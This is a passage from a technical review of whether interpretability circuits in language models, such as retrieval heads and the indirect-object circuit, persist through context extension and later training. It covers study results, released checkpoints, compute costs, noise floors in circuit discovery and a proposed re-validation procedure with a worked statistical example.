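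The real results were often like this. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how gradients pass through the network. They also repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
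| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs recur across prompts but are hardly specific to a task, whereas neuron circuits are task-specific but vary with the prompt. The general findings held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which acted as an attention sink. A paired ablation of such a circuit could therefore look reassuring only because the model needs those components for almost everything. Hand-traced circuits, such as the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, consist of heads with particular functions and may be more specific.

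The two ranking methods also produced different circuits for the same task in the same model, with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. As with retrieval-head detectors, comparing two checkpoints requires using the same method on both.

#### The last stage of OLMo-2 training

In an appendix, Li and Subramani follow OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and then through two versions of a final stage, each adding about 51 billion tokens of curated data while the learning rate falls. Here they use EAP-IG and a stricter definition that requires the circuit to appear in 95% of the lists. For the indirect-object task, using lists of the top 30% of components, necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then 9% to 13% after the final stage.

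This closely resembles the training in a context extension, except that it lacks the long documents and new positions, and it uses a similar number of tokens to Olmo 3's extension. If the indirect-object result means what it seems to, an ordinary final stage of training can make a circuit far less important without any change in context length.

The paper urges caution about its necessity figures. For most of the main stage, accuracy on addition, science questions and a task about the colours of objects was close to chance, so ablation could not lower it much. The paper calls the indirect-object task the clearest case, so this problem mainly affects the other results. It also notes that the model has only 272 components, and that removing even a few at random does a lot of damage.

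The random ablations could explain part of the fall. Suppose ablating the circuit leaves 10% accuracy both before and after the final stage, while ablating random components leaves 70% before and 20% after. Necessity falls from 0.6 to 0.1, even though the model depends on the circuit as much as before. Something similar happened on the colour task after the final stage, where ablating the circuit reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30% and ablating random components reduced it to 38–63%.

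The circuit may also have become smaller. With lists of the top 10%, or about 27 components, reuse on the indirect-object task fell from 19–26% to 7%. At the 95% threshold, that means a circuit of about two components instead of the earlier five to seven. If the circuit based on the top 30% shrank too, ablating it would remove less of the model and so do less harm.

Necessity drops sharply in both versions of the final stage, but this can't establish that the old mechanism disappeared. Ablating the original circuit again after the final stage and reporting the two accuracies separately would give much better evidence.

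### Reasoning data and long-range recall

Some further training damages the ability that context extension is supposed to create. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which keep a few ordinary attention layers and replace the rest with layers that use less compute and compress the text into a fixed-size memory. They fine-tuned these models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then gave them needle tests, which require finding facts in long texts. The table shows accuracy at 256,000 tokens on two of the harder tests.

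| Model and test | Before | Mathematics reasoning | Reasoning, old query and key weights restored | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-5B, Single-2 | 93.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 93.6 |
| HypeNet-5B, Single-3 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| HypeNet-9B, Single-2 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 78.4 |
| HypeNet-9B, Single-3 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 | 86.8 |

Training on reasoning data lowered all four scores, while ordinary instruction tuning on the Tulu-3 dataset raised them slightly or greatly. Scores on the easiest needle test stayed at 100%, so relying on that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

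Zhou and colleagues argue that worked solutions mostly train attention between nearby tokens, which pulls the query and key weights away from long-range matching. Their results from a 2-billion-parameter model support this. Training on reasoning data lowered its accuracy on Single-2 at 128,000 tokens from 88.0 to 48.4. Restoring the old query and key weights in the ordinary attention layers raised accuracy to 83.2, whereas restoring the value weights lowered it further, to 36.6, so the damage in that model was mostly to where the heads attend.

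The results are less consistent than the explanation suggests. At 32,000 tokens, training on the same mathematics data raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Single-3 from 53.0 to 98.2. Training on a different reasoning dataset raised the 5-billion-parameter model's score at 256,000 tokens from 75.2 to 91.4, and restoring the old weights reduced it to 79.4. The reasoning and instruction data also differ in topic and format, so the comparison can't isolate step-by-step reasoning as the cause.

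These models could already read long texts, so the study is about how later training can undo that ability. It doesn't trace circuits, and an ordinary transformer, with attention in every layer, may be less fragile. But a retrieval circuit that passes every check after context extension could still weaken if the developer then trains the model to reason.

### Which features of training predict change

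The studies differ in both their training and how they measure change. Those that report large changes mostly count edges, while those that report persistence mostly run the old circuit or look for heads that do the same job. The Wikipedia study used both approaches and found both large changes and persistence. Any pattern across the studies is therefore tentative, especially since none of them varies one feature of the training while keeping the rest fixed.

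The unfamiliarity of the new data is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether a circuit will change. The Wikipedia pages closely matched the style of the model's original training data, yet the edges changed within one epoch. Whether the new data relates to the circuit's task seems to matter more. Arithmetic training left the box-tracking circuit working, while training on mathematics problems and updated facts changed the circuits for those tasks. If so, training on long documents should affect circuits that retrieve distant information more than circuits for short sentences. The OLMo-2 result, if real, doesn't fit this pattern, because nothing suggests that the curated data targeted indirect objects.

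The length of training is not a reliable guide either. In both Wang and colleagues' experiments and the Wikipedia study, much of the change came early, so even a short extension run may alter a circuit. The final stage of OLMo-2-1B added only about 1.3% to the model's training tokens. The size of the weight change may be a better predictor. Gupta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had no measurable effect on suggestibility in a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights changed 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. That result comes from one model, but weight change is easy to compute for any pair of checkpoints.

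The evidence about training objectives is the weakest, because no study here compares two objectives on the same data. Zhou and colleagues got opposite results from two datasets with the same kind of supervised fine-tuning, so knowing the objective isn't enough to predict the outcome. Context extension usually keeps the next-token objective of pretraining, which gives little reason to expect circuits to break, but the OLMo-2 result is a reason not to assume that they survive.

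## Why so few before-and-after comparisons exist

Developers routinely extend context windows, and the tools for testing circuits are well established, but researchers have rarely applied those tools to the same model before and after extension. Two literature searches found only two direct comparisons, the Hunyuan-A13B study by Liang and colleagues and the small-model study by Tokui and colleagues. One search was for attention heads measured before and after extension, and the other was for whether retrieval heads survive it. Wu and colleagues had earlier correlated head scores for one pair of Llama-2 models. Dong and colleagues measured drift in hidden states and attention, and two other groups compared queries or the use of RoPE pairs.

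None of this work ablates the same circuit in both checkpoints or patches a base checkpoint's heads into its extended version. The searches for transferred sparse autoencoders and crosscoders also found nothing. These searches were brief and could have missed a comparison in an appendix, but probably not a large literature.

None of these papers explains why there are so few comparisons. Release records and memory requirements are easy to check, but we can only infer what researchers found interesting or worth publishing.

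### Which developers release both checkpoints

A before-and-after comparison needs the model saved just before context extension, but many developers release only the finished model. Fully open projects also release models from earlier stages of training, and *Olmo 3* lists Marin, Apertus and the Olmo models as examples. The table covers the main cases.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Checkpoint before extension | Checkpoint after extension |
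|---|---|---|---|
| OlmPool (26 models) | 4,096 or 8,192 to 64,000 | Released | Released |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | 8,192 to 65,536 | Released | Released, with intermediate steps |
| Instella-MoE | 4,096 to 65,536 | Released | Released |
| Yi-6B | 4,000 to 200,000 | Released | Released |
| Llama 3.1 | 8,000 to 128,000 | Unclear | Released only after further training |

Olmo 3 7B is probably the best starting point among the fully trained models, because its checkpoint before extension comes from a single run, whereas the 32B one is an average of two. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) already evaluates Olmo 3 at all three stages of base training, including eight numbered steps of the extension. The extension took 11,921 steps to cover 50 billion tokens, so the earliest of the eight, step 1,000, comes after about 4 billion. That is early enough to detect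 the kind of rapid change that Liang and colleagues saw in their first 20 billion tokens.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists public weights for every major training stage of AMD's Instella-MoE, including the stages before and after a YaRN extension. Unusually, RoPE rotates only 32 of the 128 query and key dimensions in each head. The other 96 carry content with no position encoding, so changing the rotation speeds can't affect them directly. This would make the model useful for separating content matching from position, but a poor stand-in for an ordinary RoPE model.

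The Yi models, from the Chinese company 01.AI, are older. *CNNSum* (2024), a benchmark for summarising Chinese novels, gives a RoPE base of 5 million for Yi-6B and 10 million for Yi-6B-200K. Doubling the base slows the rotation of even the slowest pair of dimensions by less than half, whereas going from 10,000 to 500,000 slows it about 47-fold. Comparing the two Yi models would therefore mostly test the effect of further training. However, *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) lists the 6B model's base as 5 million in its row for the 200,000-token versions, so anyone using the two models would need to check the settings in the model files. They would also need to confirm that the released Yi-6B is the exact checkpoint that 01.AI extended.

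Llama is the most important gap, since most research on extension recipes uses Llama models. Meta extended Llama 3.1 over about 800 billion tokens and then trained it further, according to *Olmo 3*. Even if the checkpoint from just before extension were public, comparing it with the finished model would mix the effects of extension with those of the later training. Llama 3 8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, could serve as the "before" model only if Llama 3.1 8B was trained from it. Llama comparisons have instead used models extended by outside groups, such as Llama-2-7B-80K.

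A lack of checkpoints probably explains much of why earlier work contains so few before-and-after comparisons. The Olmo 3 report dates from December 2025, OlmPool from August 2026 and Instella-MoE from September 2026, so researchers have had little time to use their checkpoints. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Yi models date from late 2023.

### What OlmPool offers

OlmPool is the largest collection of matched pairs, with 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues built to find out why some architectures extend better than others. Six models were pretrained at a context length of 4,096 tokens and twenty at 8,192, each on 140 billion tokens. Each was then trained on 10 billion more tokens to extend its context to 64,000. All 26 used the same data order and learning-rate schedule. The researchers released 38 checkpoints per model, 988 in total, covering both pretraining and extension.

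Training the pool took about 170,000 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly 6,500 per model. At $2 an hour, the rate *Olmo 3* uses for its own costs, the pool would cost about $340,000, or $13,000 per model. Few academic interpretability groups could pay for this, but they no longer need to.

The models differ in pretraining length, whether some layers use a sliding window, whether groups of heads share keys and values, and how activations are normalised. Normalisation options include QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to keep training stable. The number of potentially harmful choices in a model, out of a possible four, was enough to explain 67% of the variation in long-context scores. The combination of choices also mattered a lot. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model whose heads had their own keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared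 them.

A circuit result from one architecture may therefore not apply to another, and the pool can be used to test this. It also contains four pairs of models that differ only in their random starting weights. Comparing the models in each pair could show how much the effect of extension on a circuit varies by chance, although head numbers would not match between them.

#### Attention sinks and entropy

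Bertsch and colleagues also looked inside the models. On 100 long documents, they measured how evenly each head spreads its attention (its entropy) and how much of that attention goes to the first 100 tokens, which they count as the sink.

Models with stronger sinks did better on long text, and sink strength explained 38% of the variation in scores. Sinks were weaker in models with QK norm or sliding windows. In the sliding-window models, this was true even in the layers that still attended to the whole text. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that sinks absorb excess attention in models without QK norm, though researchers often treat them as a flaw.

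The entropy result is harder to interpret. They report that high entropy is also a good sign and that QK norm lowers it, but the earlier work they cite found higher entropy with QK norm. A strong sink should also lower entropy, other things being equal, because it concentrates attention on a few tokens. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the sink result is safer to build on.

Both results compare different architectures, so they don't show whether extension strengthened the sinks or whether the models already differed before it. Repeating the measurements on the pre-extension checkpoints, at positions inside the old window, would answer that.

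#### The missing retrieval heads

Bertsch and colleagues had less success finding retrieval heads. They hid a needle in the same documents and recorded how much attention each head gave it. Just before the answer began, models with QK norm gave the needle less attention than models without QK norm, but this attention correlated at most slightly with benchmark scores. While writing their answers, all the models had very low retrieval scores, which differed little between architectures.

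One proposed explanation is that the models are too weak for retrieval heads to be identified reliably. Another is that some other mechanism is responsible for long-context ability early in training.

Results from other models make the first explanation less convincing. Bayram counted about 100 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 after only 84 billion tokens of pretraining, and Tokui and colleagues found several in models with 0.6 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens. The choice of score may matter more. Bertsch and colleagues measured the amount of attention on the needle over the whole answer, whereas the other two studies scored heads by which token received the most attention, so a head could score low on the first measure and still count as a retrieval head on the second. Running the usual retrieval score on OlmPool would be an easy way to check this.

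Until then, anyone using the pool should first check that the circuit they want to study exists in the base checkpoint, because a model trained on 140 billion tokens may lack circuits that a finished model has.

### What long prompts cost

Attention maps get expensive quickly because their size grows with the square of the text length. A head reading n tokens produces an n × n matrix of weights. In 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so at 65,536 tokens one matrix takes

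65,536 × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention matrices. A single row of one, which holds the attention from one token to everything before it, is far smaller than the full matrix.

| Prompt length (tokens) | One head, full matrix | 1,024 heads, full matrices | 1,024 heads, one row each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 bytes | 0.8 MB | 41 KB |
| 4,096 | 34 MB | 34 GB | 8.4 MB |
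| 65,536 | 8.6 GB | 8.8 TB | 134 MB |

At 20 tokens, a researcher can save every attention map for thousands of prompts and browse them on a laptop. At 65,536 tokens, the maps for one prompt would fill more than a hundred 80 GB GPUs. Half of each map is empty because tokens can't attend to later ones, but the other half still takes up 4.4 TB. This makes it impractical to explore a circuit in the usual way, by looking through complete attention maps.

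Most tests don't need complete maps. Bertsch and colleagues measured entropy at only four positions, which takes about 111 MB per document for a model with 1,024 heads. Tokui and colleagues read only the rows that predict the first three tokens of the answer.

Those three rows were enough for a direct comparison of attention before and after extension. Tokui and colleagues ranked the tokens in each text by how much attention they received, then compared the rankings between checkpoints. Training all the weights changed the rankings more than training with the attention projections frozen, and both kinds of training made attention more concentrated. But the texts were 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long, far past the base checkpoint's window, so some of the change may reflect the base model failing at those lengths. The same test at 4,000 tokens would have taken less compute and been more informative.

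Patching is also feasible. Saving one 128-dimensional head's output at all 65,536 positions takes 17 MB, so a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the one in GPT-2 small, would need about 440 MB.

Searching for a new circuit takes more compute because it requires many runs. Ablating each of 1,024 heads separately on 100 prompts of 65,536 tokens means processing 6.7 billion tokens. Running a model takes about a third of the compute of training it on the same text, so the search would use roughly a fifth of the compute of one OlmPool extension. Testing a known circuit against 100 random sets of heads would take about a tenth as much compute as the search.

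The compute required can therefore explain why nobody has mapped whole circuits at the new lengths, but not the lack of paired tests on short prompts. Most circuit claims come from short prompts, and the checkpoints from before and after extension both work on them.

### Short tasks and benchmark scores

Circuit researchers have little reason to think about context length because their standard tasks are short. The indirect-object task fits in one sentence, and many of the sparse autoencoders and crosscoders described earlier were trained on texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens.

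Many current models are also released with their context already extended. *CNNSum* reports, for example, that the base versions of Qwen2.5 have a default window of 128,000 tokens. A researcher who finds a circuit in such a model has no older claim to re-check on short prompts. The question of whether a circuit survives extension comes up only when someone applies a result from one version to another, which is easy to do without noticing. This explanation is an inference, but it fits how researchers choose models.

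Groups that have checkpoints from an extension run usually want to know whether the training worked, which benchmarks measure directly. For *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a particularly useful series of checkpoints, from steps 2,000 to 20,000 of Qwen2.5-7B's extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. They tested the checkpoints on fictional biographies, with questions that required finding facts, reasoning about them, citing the right biography or reporting that the answer was missing.

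Retrieval accuracy peaked at about step 4,000, dipped slightly and then levelled off. Reasoning improved only a little and stayed at around 10%. The model got worse at citing sources and declining to answer as training went on. Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly adjusts the model to the new RoPE settings and adds little real ability.

That claim is about what happens inside the model, but the evidence for it is benchmark scores. Scores could also peak early if training quickly strengthened existing retrieval heads, or if new heads took over. A model can also keep changing after its accuracy levels off. In the Hunyuan-A13B run, the model's confidence in the right answer kept rising long after its needle accuracy was close to perfect. Scoring heads at each Qwen checkpoint could have helped distinguish these explanations. One of the researchers is on the Qwen team,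 so outsiders may not have the same access to those checkpoints.

Other experiments suited to a before-and-after comparison also measured only overall performance. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) extended a model's context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and compared it with a model trained at 64,000 from the start. The extended model's loss quickly approached the other's, but the comparison didn't cover whether the two models process text the same way.

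*ArchSpace* (2026) describes an even more useful pair of runs, which extended two types of model from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with the same data. One, based on Olmo 3, used YaRN, while the other, based on Qwen3.5, kept its old rotation settings. The second run changed the weights but not the rotation settings, the contrast needed to isolate the effect of training. The paper reports the results of both runs as benchmark scores.

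### A question that looked settled

Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same heads perform retrieval before and after extension, which may have discouraged others from checking. Later papers often take retrieval heads as a starting point. *DySCO* (2026), which adjusts attention while a model writes, credits Wu and colleagues with discovering a "universal set" of such heads. Lin and colleagues complain that earlier work mostly used a fixed set of heads. But "universal" can mean that every model has retrieval heads without meaning that extension leaves them unchanged, and nobody seems to have written that they skipped the comparison because they thought the answer was known. The two studies from 2026 show that some researchers still considered it worth checking.

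There is better evidence that researchers in the field were not considering the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares itself with four earlier surveys and finds that none of them covered the analysis of how long-context models work. Its own account of attention heads describes retrieval heads and some refinements, including heads that combine retrieval with reasoning.

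They then list questions that interpretability research should answer next. They ask how models use relative position encodings, since the work they cite on position-sensitive neurons covers only absolute ones. They also ask which parts of a model make it favour the beginning and end of a text, and which parts make it fail to add numbers longer than those in its training data. They do not ask whether a circuit found before context extension still works afterwards.

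The survey recommends looking for the causes of known problems, hoping to fix them. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it favours behaviours that have visibly failed. An extended model usually still gets short-text tasks right, so no visible failure prompts researchers to recheck the circuits for those tasks.

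## How much re-checking a claim needs

After context extension, a circuit claim can get anything from no re-checking to a completely new search. The positions at the two ends of that range are that circuits carry over well enough to assume they still work until a test fails, and that every new checkpoint needs fresh validation.

### Assuming that the circuit holds

Circuits found at short context may well survive extension, because extension starts from the base checkpoint's weights, adds little training compared with pretraining and usually keeps the same objective. In the closest evidence, nearly all the retrieval heads in Tokui and colleagues' models survived extension, and the box-tracking circuit in Llama-7B survived arithmetic training.

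Previous-token heads also develop in models that share no weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied them in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random seeds. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. If training from scratch keeps producing the same kind of head, a little more training seems unlikely to remove it.

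Trott also quotes a practical argument from a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues. If circuits differed from model to model, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

This position relies too much on a failed test to reveal problems, because often nobody runs a test. Most of the evidence for it concerns where attention heads attend, which is all that Trott measured. The indirect-object circuit in OLMo-2-1B may have lost much of its importance during an ordinary final stage of training.

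### Validating every checkpoint

The OLMo-2 result is the best argument for the stricter position. There is also no established record of whether circuits survive context extension, and automated searches now take a manageable amount of compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or roughly ten GPU-hours per circuit.

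Trott considers the objection that automation removes the need to generalise from one model to another, and replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. The same applies here, because a new search produces a new circuit, and someone must then decide whether it differs meaningfully from the old one. The stricter position also has no obvious limit, since if a new checkpoint invalidates a claim, a new prompt template might too.

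### The noise floor

Searches return different circuits even when the model stays the same. This variation is the noise floor, and a difference between checkpoints means little unless it exceeds it. For lists of edges, one can calculate

excess change = average overlap within a checkpoint − average overlap between checkpoints

where overlap is the Jaccard index for a pair of searches. If two searches on the same checkpoint have an index of 0.60, and searches on different checkpoints have an index of 0.57, extension has added a change of 0.03, not 0.43.

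*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The study redrew each task's prompts at random 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. The average index was only 0.56. Some of the variation comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied across prompts by about half its mean, and a fast gradient-based estimate often varied by more than its mean.

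Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redraws. Their own average is well below that, but some of the circuits were poor ones. In one comparison of search settings, the indirect-object circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit is enough to lower the index to 0.71.

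The noise floor can be low. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports indices of 0.8 to 1.0 between searches with three random seeds, in four models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3 4B. Researchers therefore need to measure the floor for their own model and task.

The wording of the prompts can matter more than which prompts are sampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Méloux and colleagues got an average index of 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging may have hidden the differences. Either way, both checkpoints should get the same templates.

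They should also get the same search method, for the reason that applied to retrieval-head detectors and to Li and Subramani's two ranking methods. Numerical noise is a smaller concern. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changes in batch size and precision did not harm probes (small classifiers that read a model's hidden states) when the prompt was fixed.

### Different edges, same computation

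Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model does. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model has to output the target word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, plus a mixture. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models.

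Their search method, ACDC, removes an edge if ablating it barely changes the output. To see whether edges found for only one band were specialised, they added those edges to the core shared by all conditions. They then compared the accuracy gain on that band with the gain on the other bands.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Share of the gain that carried over |
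|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, two searches on the same band shared less than 40% of their combined edges. But circuits were about as accurate on another draw's test prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Most differences between edge lists therefore had no measurable effect on the task.

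This makes some earlier evidence of change look weaker. The Wikipedia study by Mousavi and colleagues implied an index below a third after one epoch, not far below the index from two searches on an unchanged Pythia-1.4B. The models and methods differ, so noise may explain much less of that result than the comparison suggests. Measuring how much would require repeated searches on one checkpoint.

Makou and colleagues also removed the ten unrelated words in Pythia-160M, which shortened the prompts from 21 tokens to 11. The circuits for the two lengths had an index of 0.539. The short-prompt circuit scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on the longer ones, so it still worked at the longer length even though the two circuits had different edges. This is encouraging, but ten extra tokens are a very mild test of length.

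To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

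These experiments kept the weights fixed across conditions, so they provide no direct evidence about training. They do show that running each checkpoint's circuit in the other checkpoint is a better comparison than only comparing the lists of what each circuit contains. Both circuits need to be evaluated equally strictly, because keeping every outgoing connection of the selected parts, rather than only the selected edges, raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

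### Altered prompts and shifting families

A known circuit can also behave strangely on new prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts where its rule of dropping the repeated name should no longer give the right answer. They first added "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, so that both names occur twice. They then added another sentence, so that "Mary" occurs three times. They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured the preference for "Mary" over "John".

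| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperformed the whole model only because of how the test works. Ablating everything outside the circuit also cut the paths its heads would have used to detect the repeated "Mary". The circuit detected only the repeated "John", so it kept suppressing "John", which was the right name to suppress. A faithfulness of 2.586 is therefore a failure, and a test for change has to check for rises as well as falls.

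When Nainani and colleagues searched again on the new prompts, they found all 26 original heads. The circuits needed 10 and 20 edges beyond the original 110, and their faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.78. The claim about the heads therefore held on the new prompts, but the original circuit could no longer be said to reproduce the model.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores each edge by how much performance changes when it is ablated, instead of using fixed lists of edges. Sun then measures how similar two circuits are by the rank correlation between their scores, and applies this to 64 types of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, with numbers one to eight digits long.

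With a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the 64 types formed about five families, such as problems whose two numbers are equally long. With a cut-off of 0.4 there was one family, and near 1 every type was its own family. Whether two circuits count as the same therefore depends on the cut-off, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the results can reach either answer. The families seem meaningful, since accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 points between problems with the longer number first and the same kind of problem with it second, but this is only a correlation between family and accuracy.

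Sun also used a permutation test that would suit comparing checkpoints. The test shuffled circuits for true-or-false expressions in phi-1.5 between the groups with and without brackets, to see whether the real groups differed more than shuffled ones. To compare checkpoints, one would run several circuit searches on each and shuffle the checkpoint labels. Three searches per checkpoint allow only 10 distinct splits, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. Four allow 35, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03.

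### What exactly carries over

These studies show that one part of a claim can survive while another fails. Trott proposes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The right-hand column applies them to context extension.

| Correspondence | Question about the extended checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Functional | Does the head still meet the definition of its role? |
| Positional | Is it the same head in the same layer? |
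| Relational | Does it still work with the same other parts? |
| Developmental | Did it form at the same stage of training? |
| Configurational | Does it occupy the same region of weight or activation space? |

In Trott's data, timing was much more consistent than position. Across seeds of the same model size, the growth of previous-token attention correlated at 0.99 on average, but in the smallest models the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. With context extension, the extended checkpoint inherits every head's position from the original, so a change in position would be informative. The two checkpoints share all their earlier development, so comparing its timing would reveal nothing new.

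"The circuit still holds" can mean four different claims. "The same heads" is a positional claim, and "the same function" is a functional one. The other two are about causal importance, and none of the five categories covers how much the model depends on a head. Someone who writes that a circuit generalises to the extended model should therefore say which correspondence they tested and whether they measured dependence.

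### A graded procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. It starts with the informative test that takes the least work and ends with the noisiest one.

1. Rerun the original ablation or patching test on the original prompts, in both checkpoints. This tests causal importance on short prompts.
2. Rescore the heads on the same prompts. This tests their function, as far as attention patterns and copying can show it.
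3. Sweep the prompt length by adding filler, using both checkpoints inside the old window and only the extended one beyond it. This tests causal importance on long prompts.
4. If any step fails, rediscover the circuit from scratch, with at least four searches per condition and one search method. This tests whether the heads are the same.

The circuit has to be faithful on the base checkpoint first, because otherwise there is nothing for context extension to preserve. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports one automatically discovered indirect-object circuit with a faithfulness of −0.12 on the kind of prompts used to find it.

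Passing the first three steps does not show that a new search would return the same heads, as the box-tracking circuit illustrates. A claim that the listed heads are the only important ones therefore needs the fourth step, whatever the results of the first three. Any new heads should also be tested on prompts that were not used to choose them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selects heads on one sample of prompts and tests them on another, comparing them with random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

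### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on 200 short prompts in the base checkpoint, with a standard error of 0.02. The researcher calculates this by dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's. Averaging per-prompt ratios would be risky, because a ratio can become huge when the full model scores the two answers almost equally. In one case from Wu, Tonin and Cevher, a prompt's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one.

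Before testing the extended checkpoint, the researcher writes down a stopping rule:

- A change of up to 0.05 in either direction is acceptable.
- The test passes if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that range, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it.
- If the interval crosses a limit, the researcher adds 600 prompts once and then stops. A result that is still undecided counts as a failure.

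Because the rule allows two looks at the data, each uses a 97.5% interval, which keeps the overall error rate to at most 5%.

The extended checkpoint scores 0.86, also with a standard error of 0.02. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028. But both checkpoints read the same prompts and tend to find the same ones hard. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the paired standard error is

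√(2 × 0.02² × (1 − 0.75)) = 0.014

The interval for the change then runs from −0.072 to −0.008. It includes −0.05, so the researcher adds the 600 prompts. The base checkpoint still scores 0.90 and the extended one now scores 0.87, a change of −0.03. With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves and the interval narrows to −0.046 to −0.014. Faithfulness has fallen, but by an acceptable amount, so the first step passes.

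The researcher doesn't need to know the correlation in advance. They can redraw the prompts at random many times, keeping each prompt's two results together, and see how much the difference between the checkpoints varies. Testing each checkpoint separately is not a substitute, because a circuit could beat random heads significantly in one checkpoint and narrowly miss significance in the other without any real change between them.

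The interval covers only variation between prompts. To estimate how much ordinary training changes faithfulness, the researcher also compares the base checkpoint with one saved shortly before it and finds a difference of 0.01. About a third of the observed fall could therefore have happened without extension. Faithfulness, the circuit's score divided by the full model's, can also fall when the circuit works exactly as before. If the circuit's score stays at 3.15 while the full model's rises from 3.50 to 3.62, faithfulness falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

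For the second step, the rule allows two of the circuit's 26 heads to score outside the range seen between two halves of the prompts on the base checkpoint. Only one does, so this step passes too. The third step gives these results:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Base checkpoint | Extended checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 16,000 | – | 0.62 |

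The checkpoints' scores stay close up to 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the extended checkpoint scores 0.25 lower than it does on the original prompts. This is a clear failure, so the researcher runs four new searches in that checkpoint at each of those two lengths. The average Jaccard index is 0.58 for pairs of circuits found at the same length and 0.41 for pairs found at different lengths. None of the other 34 ways to split the eight circuits into two groups of four gives as large a gap.

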